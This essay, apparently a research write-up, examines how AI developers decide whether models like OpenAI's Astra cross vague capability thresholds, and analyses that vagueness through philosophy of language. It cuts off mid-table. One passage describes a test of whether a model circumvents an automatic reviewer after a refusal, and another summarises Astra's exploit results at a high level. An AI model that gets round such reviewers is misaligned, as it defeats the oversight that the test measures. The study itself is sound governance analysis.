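# What a pass or fail against a vague capability threshold tells us about the model and the threshold

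## How AI developers judge a model against a capability threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the companies will use when a model reaches them. Before a release, and sometimes well before it, the developer tests the model and gives a verdict on whether it has crossed a threshold. Most thresholds are written in ordinary words, such as "significantly help" or "dramatic acceleration", so a verdict depends both on what the model can do and on how someone at the company interpreted the words.

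In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold under our Preparedness Framework." It released the model two days later. Astra is evidently good at attacking computer systems, but from this sentence alone readers can't tell how good a model has to be before OpenAI counts it as Critical, or whether the company had established that Astra was that good or was just being cautious. The answers depend on how a developer reaches its verdict.

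### What a crossing triggers

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists all twelve, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA as well as less familiar companies such as Magic and Naver. Anthropic still describes its framework as voluntary, but Williams and Freund note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such documents.

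Companies differ considerably in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a qualitatively new route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model with High capability, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would meet that standard.

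OpenAI began to act on Astra before it had decided whether the model had Critical cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026 it determined that the model might have them, and according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Eleven days later many Astra workloads were still on hold until they could move to more secure infrastructure.

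Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, defines each "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe risks. It considers a model that reaches neither kind of level acceptable to develop and release. A model that reaches one can still be released if Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk acceptable once safeguards are in place. For critical levels, that judgement draws on a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is under control. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind may also consider what capabilities rival models already offer with few safeguards.

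Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it doesn't unconditionally promise to follow the industry list. At the threshold for known weapons, it will maintain existing protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. At the threshold for automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development activity, and outside review of its risk reports. Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 because a developer who slows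 down alone will fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development if it has a model past the automated-research threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### From a threat model to a signature

Each framework leads from a worry about the world to a decision inside a company, by roughly the same steps.

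Developers start with a threat model, an account of how a person, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm. For example, OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold reflects its concern that a single actor could use a model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The developer bases the threshold's wording on the threat model. A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

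Some thresholds include numbers. Anthropic explains "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as a doubling of its rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at baseline. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year (3 from more computing power, times 3 from better algorithms), a doubled rate multiplies it by about 81, since two ordinary years give 9 × 9. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a comparable test, but it requires a generation of progress to take one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the pace to hold for several months. The two companies have similar fears but chose different speed-ups, twofold and fivefold, over different baselines. Anthropic's test also still requires judgement, because it asks whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.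 "Plausible" is vague, in that it has borderline cases that no further measurement of the model would settle.

Developers cannot safely test whether a novice could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use proxy tests that stand in for the real ability. OpenAI tests models for sensitive knowledge at five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. To test Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI used ExploitBench, in which a model has to develop working attacks from known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%. Some of those vulnerabilities could have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 high-severity flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown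 flaws.

In such tests, OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound.

In the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a test score does not by itself decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It can serve as a warning, but only if there is a cut-off to compare it with. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance at which a model may have reached the capability threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and can adjust an alert threshold if a model sets it off but still seems far from that level. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because they could miss new risks or prove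 too conservative. It now says it cannot give much detail beforehand on which evaluations it will base its decision on.

Expert judgement settles whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI writes of "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it can order what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human specialists. For Astra, experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built what OpenAI describes as a full browser compromise. When the browser opened a single HTML file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the machine. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI may well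 hold more evidence than it published, but someone still had to decide that the evidence was enough.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The group only makes recommendations. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. Since the summer, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes.

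Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the holder of that post decides what a threshold's words mean. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models.

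It is harder to identify who signs off at Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, said that corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council would approve response plans. For limited releases to trusted testers, the company now refers to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new governance section as thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Much the same is true of the other two developers. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will, for now, "effectively be grading its own homework".

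Readers usually find the result in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, their results and its safeguards. The card for GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI (2026), has the Critical verdict in its first section, and OpenAI kept adding to the card after the release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering all of its public models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must use these reports to discuss whether it believes it has crossed each relevant threshold, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The verdict in a risk report is therefore part of an argument about everything the company is running, whereas the verdict in a system card normally concerns one model at release.

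### Why "pass" and "fail" mislead

Reporting verdicts as passes and fails can be confusing, because a high score is worrying in some tests and reassuring in others. A model passes a test of dangerous capability by succeeding at something dangerous, so Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench counted towards crossing a threshold. In the same post, OpenAI describes a test of how the model behaves after an automatic reviewer refuses to let it take some action. The model fails if it retries a similar command or gets around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it.

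Anthropic's policy also uses "pass" in two conflicting senses. A model that has "passed" a threshold has crossed it, while safeguards that are "passing" an exercise by hired attackers have withstood the attacks. "Crossed" and "not crossed" are unambiguous, so they are better names for the two plain verdicts.

### What a reader can learn from a verdict

Some kinds of threshold avoid these difficulties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Developers can count it easily, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do with catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI developers lack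 the accident records to estimate these. Meta has proposed outcome thresholds, under which a developer starts from an intolerable outcome and judges whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. Most frameworks use capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model has crossed a compute threshold, but the Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold among its open questions.

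A reader may learn about the model, the standard, the evidence or a decision from a verdict against a capability threshold, depending largely on what the reader already knew. For example, someone who roughly knows what OpenAI means by Critical but has heard nothing about Astra's tests learns from the verdict that the model's cyberattack ability is at least that high.

A security specialist who has studied the browser and operating-system results already knows roughly what Astra can do. From the verdict, the specialist learns that OpenAI, on this occasion, interpreted the threshold as low enough for Astra to reach. OpenAI's own paraphrase hints at a fairly relaxed reading, since it mentions "many well-protected systems" and leaves out both "critical" and "of all severity levels", though this could just be simpler language for a general audience.

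A developer's judgment also depends on when it is made. In August, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out a Critical level. It made a firmer statement in September, which it attributes to further evidence and evaluations, while the threshold's wording stayed the same. The evidence had become stronger, but Astra may have been just as capable in August.

The verdict also came with a decision to strengthen Astra's safeguards and restrict access to its most advanced cyber functions. A developer can take such precautions without asserting that the model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did in August. The consequences attached to a verdict can also influence it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a crossing could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company rewrote the policy partly because this gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing.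 A "not crossed" verdict under that policy may partly reflect this incentive.

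## What makes a capability threshold vague

Incentives can affect a verdict only where a threshold's wording leaves the developer some choice. Much of that choice comes from vagueness, which philosophers and linguists have studied mostly in simpler words such as "tall" and "expensive".

*Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics*, a chapter on how vague words behave in conversation, uses as its main example a row of 100 bottles of wine priced from $1 to $100 in one-dollar steps. The $100 bottle is expensive and the $1 bottle isn't. The $50 bottle is a borderline case, because a fluent English speaker may be unable to say whether it is expensive, and learning more about the bottles wouldn't help her decide. "Expensive" also tolerates small changes, so anyone who calls the $51 bottle expensive can hardly deny that the $50 one is. Borderline cases make a word vague, and tolerance explains why nobody can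 find the price at which the bottles become expensive.

A model is a borderline case for a capability threshold if the threshold's wording neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. An assessor who knew everything about such a model, including every answer it would give and how often each kind of user would succeed with and without it, would still be unsure of the verdict because the doubt comes from the wording. If knowing all this would settle the verdict, the doubt was about the model.

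### Ignorance, generality, ambiguity and open texture

Assessors are often unsure of a verdict simply because they don't know how capable the model is. Barker points out in the encyclopedia article *Vagueness* that "prime" isn't vague, so anyone who is unsure whether a large number is prime must be unsure of its factors. Some of OpenAI's doubt about Astra in August 2026 was presumably about how capable the model was, since the company became more confident after further tests.

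A word can be general without being vague. "Prime" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases. Similarly, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers both chemical and biological ones, which differ greatly, but nerve gas and smallpox both clearly count.

An ambiguous phrase has two or more separate meanings, and its author can remove the ambiguity by choosing one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mentioned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". As Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that April, readers could take this to mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 makes clear that Anthropic means the rate of improvement. (According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met this threshold.)

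Barker describes a test for ambiguity, which he takes from Zwicky and Sadock. "Ann went to the bank and Bill did too" can't mean that Ann went to a riverbank and Bill to a financial institution, so "bank" is ambiguous. "Bill is tall, and his six-year-old daughter is too" is fine, although the standard of height is quite different for each, so "tall" is not ambiguous in this way. "Significantly help" behaves like "tall", because it makes sense to say that a model significantly helps novices and experts too, even though the help that counts as significant may differ.

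An assessor who knew everything about a model still couldn't tell whether it met an ambiguous threshold, so the test above doesn't separate ambiguity from vagueness. If choosing one of a few distinct meanings would settle the case, the problem is ambiguity rather than vagueness. Anthropic clarified what has to double, but the word "plausible" in the same threshold is still vague.

"Open texture", a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, is the possibility that a word has no settled application to cases nobody foresaw. For example, a model might know nothing useful about weapons but be able to train a small, specialised model that does. It is unclear whether this counts as "helping" a weapon maker, because the people who wrote the threshold may never have considered help of this sort, not because the amount of help is middling. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* defines open texture as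 something no set of stipulations can remove, so on that definition even a threshold made entirely of numbers would have some. Loose wording can be an advantage because it lets assessors include a danger that the threshold's writers missed.

### Anthropic's weapons threshold, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's threshold for "non-novel" weapons applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as undergraduate degrees in science or engineering) to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". If an assessor knew everything about the model, how much of this would still be unsettled?

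Anthropic's threshold is vague about what it means to "significantly help" someone make a weapon. Suppose a model raises a chemistry graduate's chance of making the weapon within a year from 1% to 3%. The graduate is now three times as likely to succeed, but would still fail 97 times out of 100. The word "significantly" doesn't settle whether that increase is enough. Anthropic doesn't give a success rate or a time limit for this threshold. It doesn't state a baseline either, so the assessor also has to decide whether to compare the model with a web search, a textbook or a rival's AI.

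Other developers have chosen similar words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the industry's thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". Amazon specifies that the comparison is with other publicly available research or tools, so an assessor does not also have to choose a baseline.

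"Basic technical backgrounds" describes people, so an assessor can't determine whom it includes by studying the model. The undergraduate degree is a clear case, but it's unclear whether to include a laboratory technician with twenty years' experience and no degree, or a software engineer who has never held a pipette. The word "groups" makes this harder, because ten graduates in different sciences may together have far more than a basic background.

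"Create/obtain and deploy" seems ambiguous as well as vague. It could mean that the model must help with the whole sequence, or that help with one stage is enough if people can then complete the rest. A model that explains very well how to grow a pathogen but is useless on how to spread it would cross the threshold only in the second sense. Anthropic could fix this ambiguity with a sentence, but it would still have to say how much help at a given stage is enough.

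The phrase "chemical and/or biological weapons" causes little trouble, even though the boundary between the two categories is vague. Ricin, a poison from a plant, is hard to class as chemical rather than biological, but it is clearly one or the other, which is all the threshold requires. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* gives the similar example of chartreuse, which may not be clearly green or clearly yellow but is clearly one of the two. Following the philosopher Kit Fine, the chapter calls such links between vague words "penumbral connections".

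"Serious potential for catastrophic damages" is vague in two ways. An assessor has to decide how bad the damage must be and how likely the weapon must be to cause it. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and has not adopted any specific statutory definition.

Anthropic is much more exact about novel weapons. It specifies in footnotes that the harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the comparison could be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI likewise measures the help a model gives novices with known biological and chemical threats against a baseline of unlimited access to 2021 tools. Such notes rule out many interpretations without removing all the vagueness. For example, Anthropic gives hundreds as an example of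 the "small number" of specialists a model might replace, but that could mean 200 or 900.

### Why a number may not help

Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people know when they are approaching them. But a number makes a threshold more precise only if the rest of the wording is precise enough too. For example, part of Magic's cyber threshold specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with 3 months and $1 million of computing power, but it still depends on whether this person has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

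OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement have the same problem. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" its framework, but its verdict on Astra two weeks later still used the 2025 wording for cybersecurity.

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' position in 2024. This definition gives a baseline but doesn't quantify the effect. A researcher who writes code all day would gain a lot from such an assistant, while one who mostly thinks about theory might gain little, so it isn't obvious how large the equivalent effect would be across the company.

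The Critical threshold requires a model capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI does not specify which tasks the agent must do or which humans it must surpass. For the lagging indicator, the model must cause a generation of progress in one fifth of the time that "equivalent progress in 2024" took, and must do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation, and 4 weeks as an example of the faster pace.

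One fifth is an exact number, but an assessor also needs to know the baseline it applies to. OpenAI's example of 4 weeks implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. But an assessor might get 15 weeks by counting from one announcement to the next, or 30 by counting from the start of a project to its release (both figures are invented). The required time would then be 3 weeks or 6, so a generation that takes 4 weeks would be fast enough only on the longer count.

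To judge whether a later improvement is "equivalent progress" to the step from o1 to o3, we need a measure for comparing the two. The result may differ between tests of mathematics, programming and long projects. A test on which models already score close to 100% will show almost no progress, however much better the next model is.

The duration matters too, because "several months" could reasonably mean three or six. At five times the 2024 pace, three months bring 15 months' worth of progress, so an assessor who insists on six will wait through another 15 months' worth before declaring that the model has crossed the threshold. It is also unclear whether one slow month would mean that the pace was not sustained.

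Knowing everything about the model and OpenAI's internal records would not answer any of these questions. They matter less when a model clearly meets one indicator, because meeting either one is enough to cross the threshold.

### Counting the admissible readings

An admissible reading of a threshold is a precise version that fits the threshold's wording and purpose. For "significantly help", neither "raises the chance of success by any amount" nor "guarantees success" is admissible. The first leaves out "significantly", and the second is too strict because something can help a great deal without guaranteeing success.

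Even so, a threshold that leaves several dimensions open has many admissible readings. Suppose Anthropic's weapons threshold allows three reasonable choices of actor (any science graduate, a biology graduate, or a small group), two of task (making the weapon, or making and deploying it), three of baseline (web search, the AI models of 2023, or today's free models) and three of how much the chance of success must rise. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 readings. A choice between two time limits would double that to 108.

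These readings can lead to different verdicts even when assessors understand the model perfectly. For example, a biology graduate might have a 4% chance of making a weapon with web search, 6% with the best free AI model, and 10% with the new model. The table shows the verdict under six readings that differ only in the baseline and the required rise.

| Baseline | Chance must at least double | Chance must rise by 5 points | Chance must rise by 10 points |
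|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (4% to 10%) | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Best free AI model (6% to 10%) | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The model crosses the threshold on two of six readings. This does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that it has crossed. Adding readings to the list could change that fraction, and there is no further fact about the model for such a probability to be about.

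Models are also harder to rank when a threshold depends on several dimensions. Wine bottles have a single price, so a bottle that costs more than an expensive one is also expensive. But if one model is better at helping lone novices and another is better at helping trained groups, each could cross the threshold on a reading where the other doesn't. When one model has crossed, an assessor can safely infer that a second has too only if the second is at least as capable on every dimension that matters.

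### A hundred checkpoints

Vagueness remains even when a developer fixes all of these dimensions except one. Consider a biology graduate working alone for a year on the whole task, with a 1% chance of success using web search. A developer saves 100 successive checkpoints, or copies of a model at different stages of training. Checkpoint 1 leaves the graduate's chance at 1%, and each later checkpoint adds half a percentage point, so that checkpoint 100 raises it to 50.5%. Everyone knows these figures exactly. Now consider this argument:

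1. Checkpoint 1 does not significantly help the graduate.
2. If a checkpoint does not significantly help the graduate, the next checkpoint does not either.
3. Therefore, checkpoint 100 does not significantly help the graduate.

Premise 1 is clearly true, because checkpoint 1 adds nothing to a web search. Applying premise 2 ninety-nine times leads to the conclusion, which is absurd because checkpoint 100 raises a 1-in-100 chance to better than even. This is a version of the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a collection of grains into a heap.

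Premise 2, which expresses tolerance, is the one to examine. It is hard to reject even though everyone in this example knows the exact rates, because nobody could explain why checkpoint 26 is acceptable and checkpoint 27 is not. When the rates are unknown, another reason to believe it is that people can't detect such small differences. In a version of the paradox from the philosopher Diana Raffman, a row of coloured chips runs from red to yellow, and neighbouring chips look identical. Neighbouring checkpoints would also look identical in any realistic experiment, because researchers would need more than 100,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 25% from one of 25.5%.

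A better reason is that half a point is too little to matter. This is roughly true, but it supports only the weaker claim that each checkpoint is nearly as insignificant as the one before. That claim doesn't lead to the absurd conclusion, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

The developer could also make premise 2 false by defining "significantly" as a rise of at least 10 points. Checkpoint 21 would then be the first to cross the threshold, and the premise would fail between checkpoints 20 and 21. Such a rule is useful, but nobody would think checkpoint 21 noticeably more dangerous than checkpoint 20. The developer chose this boundary, and others would have fitted the original wording equally well.

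### What a borderline verdict reports

In ordinary logic, if premise 1 is true and the conclusion is false, premise 2 must fail at some step. Philosophers disagree about what that implies, so they also disagree about what a developer is reporting when it says that a borderline model, such as checkpoint 30, has crossed the threshold.

Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that people don't know. On this view, checkpoint 27 might be the first that significantly helps. If so, the verdict on checkpoint 30 is true, but the developer has only guessed at a hidden fact. Knowing everything about the model would not reveal this fact, because it concerns what "significantly" means. Barker notes that epistemicism leaves classical logic intact, so every model either has or has not crossed a threshold.

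The main objection is that nothing seems to put the boundary at checkpoint 27 rather than 28. Words get their meanings from how people use them, and nobody uses "significantly" that precisely. Williamson replies that meaning depends on use in ways too complicated for anyone to trace. That may be believable for "tall", which millions of people use every day, but it is harder to believe of a phrase that a company wrote a few years ago to guide its own decisions.

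Under supervaluationism, which Fine developed for vague language, a statement is true if it holds on every admissible reading and false if it fails on every one. Suppose the admissible readings of the threshold require a rise of anywhere between 5 and 20 points. Checkpoint 11 is then the first to cross on the most lenient reading, and checkpoint 41 is the first on the strictest. The claim that a checkpoint has crossed is therefore false for checkpoints 1 to 10, true for checkpoints 41 to 100, and neither true nor false for those in between. A developer who says that checkpoint 30 has crossed overstates the case, unless the developer means only that it has crossed on the reading they have adopted. "Checkpoint 30 either has crossed or has not" is still true, because it holds on every reading.

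Barker explains why this leaves some people unsatisfied. Each reading has a first checkpoint that crosses, so "some checkpoint is the first to cross" is true on all of them. But the first checkpoint differs between readings, so no particular checkpoint is the first to cross on all of them. A supervaluationist can answer that the same is true of ricin, which is chemical or biological without clearly being either. That makes the result less strange, but many people who find premise 2 compelling wanted to deny that there is any first checkpoint.

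Contextualists hold that the correct use of a vague word depends on the context. Raffman and Stewart Shapiro have developed versions on which competent speakers may judge a borderline case either way. The developer may say that checkpoint 30 has crossed the threshold, say that it hasn't, or decline to answer. According to *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics*, once everyone in a conversation accepts that a $51 bottle is expensive, they must agree that a $52 bottle is, and can no longer say that a $50 bottle isn't, though they can decline to judge it. A verdict on checkpoint 30 would constrain later verdicts on its neighbours in the same way. On this view, a borderline verdict reports a decision about how to use the words. Barker observes that such a statement can inform listeners about the standard even if they already know all about the thing described.

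The purpose of a judgement can also affect the answer. In an example from the same chapter, a $50 bottle of wine might be expensive for cooking but not for a wedding present. Similarly, a developer could reasonably count checkpoint 30 as a significant help when deciding whether to filter dangerous questions, but not when deciding whether to stop development.

Critics of contextualism reply that the paradox is just as strong when the context stays the same. If one committee looks at all 100 checkpoints on a single sheet, for a single purpose, premise 2 is as tempting as ever. Raffman answers that a person's state of mind changes as they move along the series, so the context does not stay the same. Contextualism also implies that a threshold in a safety framework restrains a developer less than readers might expect. If speakers may classify a borderline case either way, the developer can't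 be wrong about one as long as its other verdicts are consistent with its choice.

### Vagueness about what is borderline

Developers could add a third verdict, "borderline", for checkpoints 11 to 40, but this would not avoid the problem, because the boundary between the clear cases and the borderline ones is itself vague. This is called higher-order vagueness. The limits of 11 and 40 came from the assumption that a reading of "significant" must require a rise of between 5 and 20 points. If a rise of 4.5 points is not clearly too small to be significant, checkpoint 10 may be borderline too.

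Barker describes Williamson's way of representing it, based on which precise readings are close enough to one another to count as alternatives. For example, a reading that requires a 10-point rise might have as its alternatives all the readings within 2 points of it. Checkpoint 21 crosses on the original reading. To have *definitely* crossed, a checkpoint must cross on all the alternatives, including the one that requires 12 points, and checkpoint 25 is the first to do so. To have *definitely definitely* crossed, it must also cross on all the alternatives to those alternatives. That requires a 14-point rise, which checkpoint 29 is the first to reach. Checkpoints 25 to 28 have definitely crossed, but it isn't definite that they have.

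The levels differ because closeness doesn't carry over from one step to the next. With a 2-point margin, 10 is close to 12 and 12 is close to 14, but 10 is not close to 14. Barker objects that someone still has to find and justify the right relation between readings. The 2-point margin here is arbitrary, and the wording of Anthropic's threshold gives no reason to prefer it to a margin of 1 or 3. A developer that adds a "borderline" verdict therefore has to explain two vague boundaries instead of one. The extra verdict can still be useful because it lets the developer admit that its measurements have not settled the question.

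## What a verdict says about the model and what it says about the standard

A verdict depends on the model's degree, which is how much of the relevant ability it has, and on the standard, which is the degree at which the developer takes the threshold to lie. A reader who hears "crossed" learns that the degree is at least as high as the standard, but may have known little about either beforehand. Barker (2002) works out in *The Dynamics of Vagueness* what people learn from "Feynman is tall", a sentence with the same structure.

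### What hearers learn from "Feynman is tall"

Someone who has never met Feynman learns something about his height from this sentence. But Barker also imagines a party where everyone can see how tall Feynman is. A visitor asks what counts as tall in this part of the world, and the host answers that around here, Feynman is tall. The visitor learns nothing new about Feynman, only that the local standard for tallness is no higher than his height. Barker calls the ordinary use of the sentence descriptive and the use at the party metalinguistic. He calls narrowing down a standard "sharpening".

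To make this exact, Barker represents what people in a conversation jointly assume as a set of possible worlds, each of which is one way things might be for all they know. Each world includes a height for Feynman and a standard for "tall", because people can be unsure how those around them use a word. When hearers accept the sentence, they keep the worlds in which his height reaches the standard and discard the others:

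updated set = every world *c* in the old set for which height(*c*) ≥ standard(*c*)

Barker illustrates the rule with eight worlds, with heights and standards in centimetres.

| World | Standard for "tall" | Feynman's height | Do hearers keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 183 | Yes |
| 2 | 180 | 181 | Yes |
| 3 | 180 | 179 | No |
| 4 | 180 | 177 | No |
| 5 | 184 | 181 | No |
| 6 | 182 | 181 | No |
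| 7 | 180 | 181 | Yes |
| 8 | 178 | 181 | Yes |

Hearers who start with worlds 1 to 4 agree that the standard is 180 cm but don't know Feynman's height. They keep worlds 1 and 2, so they learn that he is 181 or 183 cm tall and nothing about the word "tall". Hearers who start with worlds 5 to 8 can see that he is 181 cm tall but are unsure of the standard. They keep worlds 7 and 8, so they learn only that the standard is 180 or 178 cm. Barker thinks people are normally unsure of both. If they start with all eight worlds, they keep 1, 2, 7 and 8, and learn something about both Feynman's height and the standard for "tall".

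Barker (2013), in *Negotiating Taste*, charts the same idea, with height on the horizontal axis and the standard on the vertical. Accepting the sentence removes every possibility above the diagonal, where the standard exceeds Feynman's height. If hearers know the standard, their possibilities form a wide, flat strip, and the diagonal cuts off the left end, where Feynman is short. If they know his height, the strip is tall and thin, and the diagonal cuts off the top, where the standard is strict.

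The eight worlds leave out most of the possible combinations of height and standard. Four heights and four standards make 16 pairs, and the sentence is true in six of them. In one of the six, Feynman is only 179 cm tall and the standard is 178 cm. A hearer who considers all 16 pairs possible can therefore conclude less about his height than one who considers only the eight worlds.

Hearers who learn about the standard for one kind of thing can't apply it to another. Barker notes that nobody objects to "Give this tall glass to that short basketball player", although the player is far taller than the glass. Similarly, a reader who learns roughly where OpenAI puts its Critical threshold for cybersecurity learns little about where it puts the one for biology.

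People can also reveal a standard in passing. Someone who hears Barker's sentence "John's bald uncle died" learns of a death and something about what the speaker counts as bald. Similarly, if a developer describes its safeguards for "our High-capability models", readers who already understand those models well can infer something about the High standard without seeing a verdict.

### Why measurements leave the standard alone

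"Feynman is six feet tall" contains the word "tall" but wouldn't have helped the visitor at the party. Barker's explanation is that "Mary is two metres tall" is true in a world if Mary would count as tall there with the standard temporarily set at two metres. This temporary standard replaces the world's own standard, which therefore doesn't affect whether hearers keep that world. For example, Mary could be two metres tall in a world where the standard is 2.1 metres and she isn't tall.

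Comparatives work similarly. "Feynman is taller than Bill" is true if there is some height that Feynman reaches and Bill doesn't, and again the world's own standard for "tall" doesn't matter. Linguists disagree about whether to analyse comparatives this way or as direct comparisons of two maximum heights, but Barker shows that hearers learn nothing about the standard on either analysis.

Much of a system card consists of measurements and comparisons, such as Astra's score on ExploitBench and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could study any number of these results without learning how good a model has to be before OpenAI counts it as Critical. But once they have studied the results, they are in the same position as the visitor at the party when they hear the verdict.

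On Barker's account, a word such as "definitely" makes a claim stronger. Feynman is definitely tall if he counts as tall on every standard that people in the conversation still consider possible, so a hearer who accepts "Feynman is definitely tall" learns more about his height than from "Feynman is tall".

Barker also describes sentences that are almost entirely about a standard. Someone who says "Feynman was stupid to dance like that" takes it for granted that he danced, and adds only that such dancing is enough to count as stupid. Barker lists "prudent" among the words that work this way. He is fairly cautious about this analysis and accepts that others may be possible. If he is right, anyone who says that a company was prudent to hold back a model reveals what they consider prudent, but does not directly tell readers how dangerous the model was.

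### Nine possibilities

The same reasoning applies to verdicts. Suppose a threshold covers models that "dramatically accelerate" a developer's research. The model's degree is a multiplier, so 1.8 means research goes 1.8 times as fast with the model as without it. A reader thinks the multiplier could be 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2 and the standard could be 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5, and considers all nine pairs equally likely. These figures are invented. The table shows the correct verdict for each pair.

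| | Standard 1.5 | Standard 2.0 | Standard 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiplier 1.4** | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| **Multiplier 1.8** | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| **Multiplier 2.2** | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |

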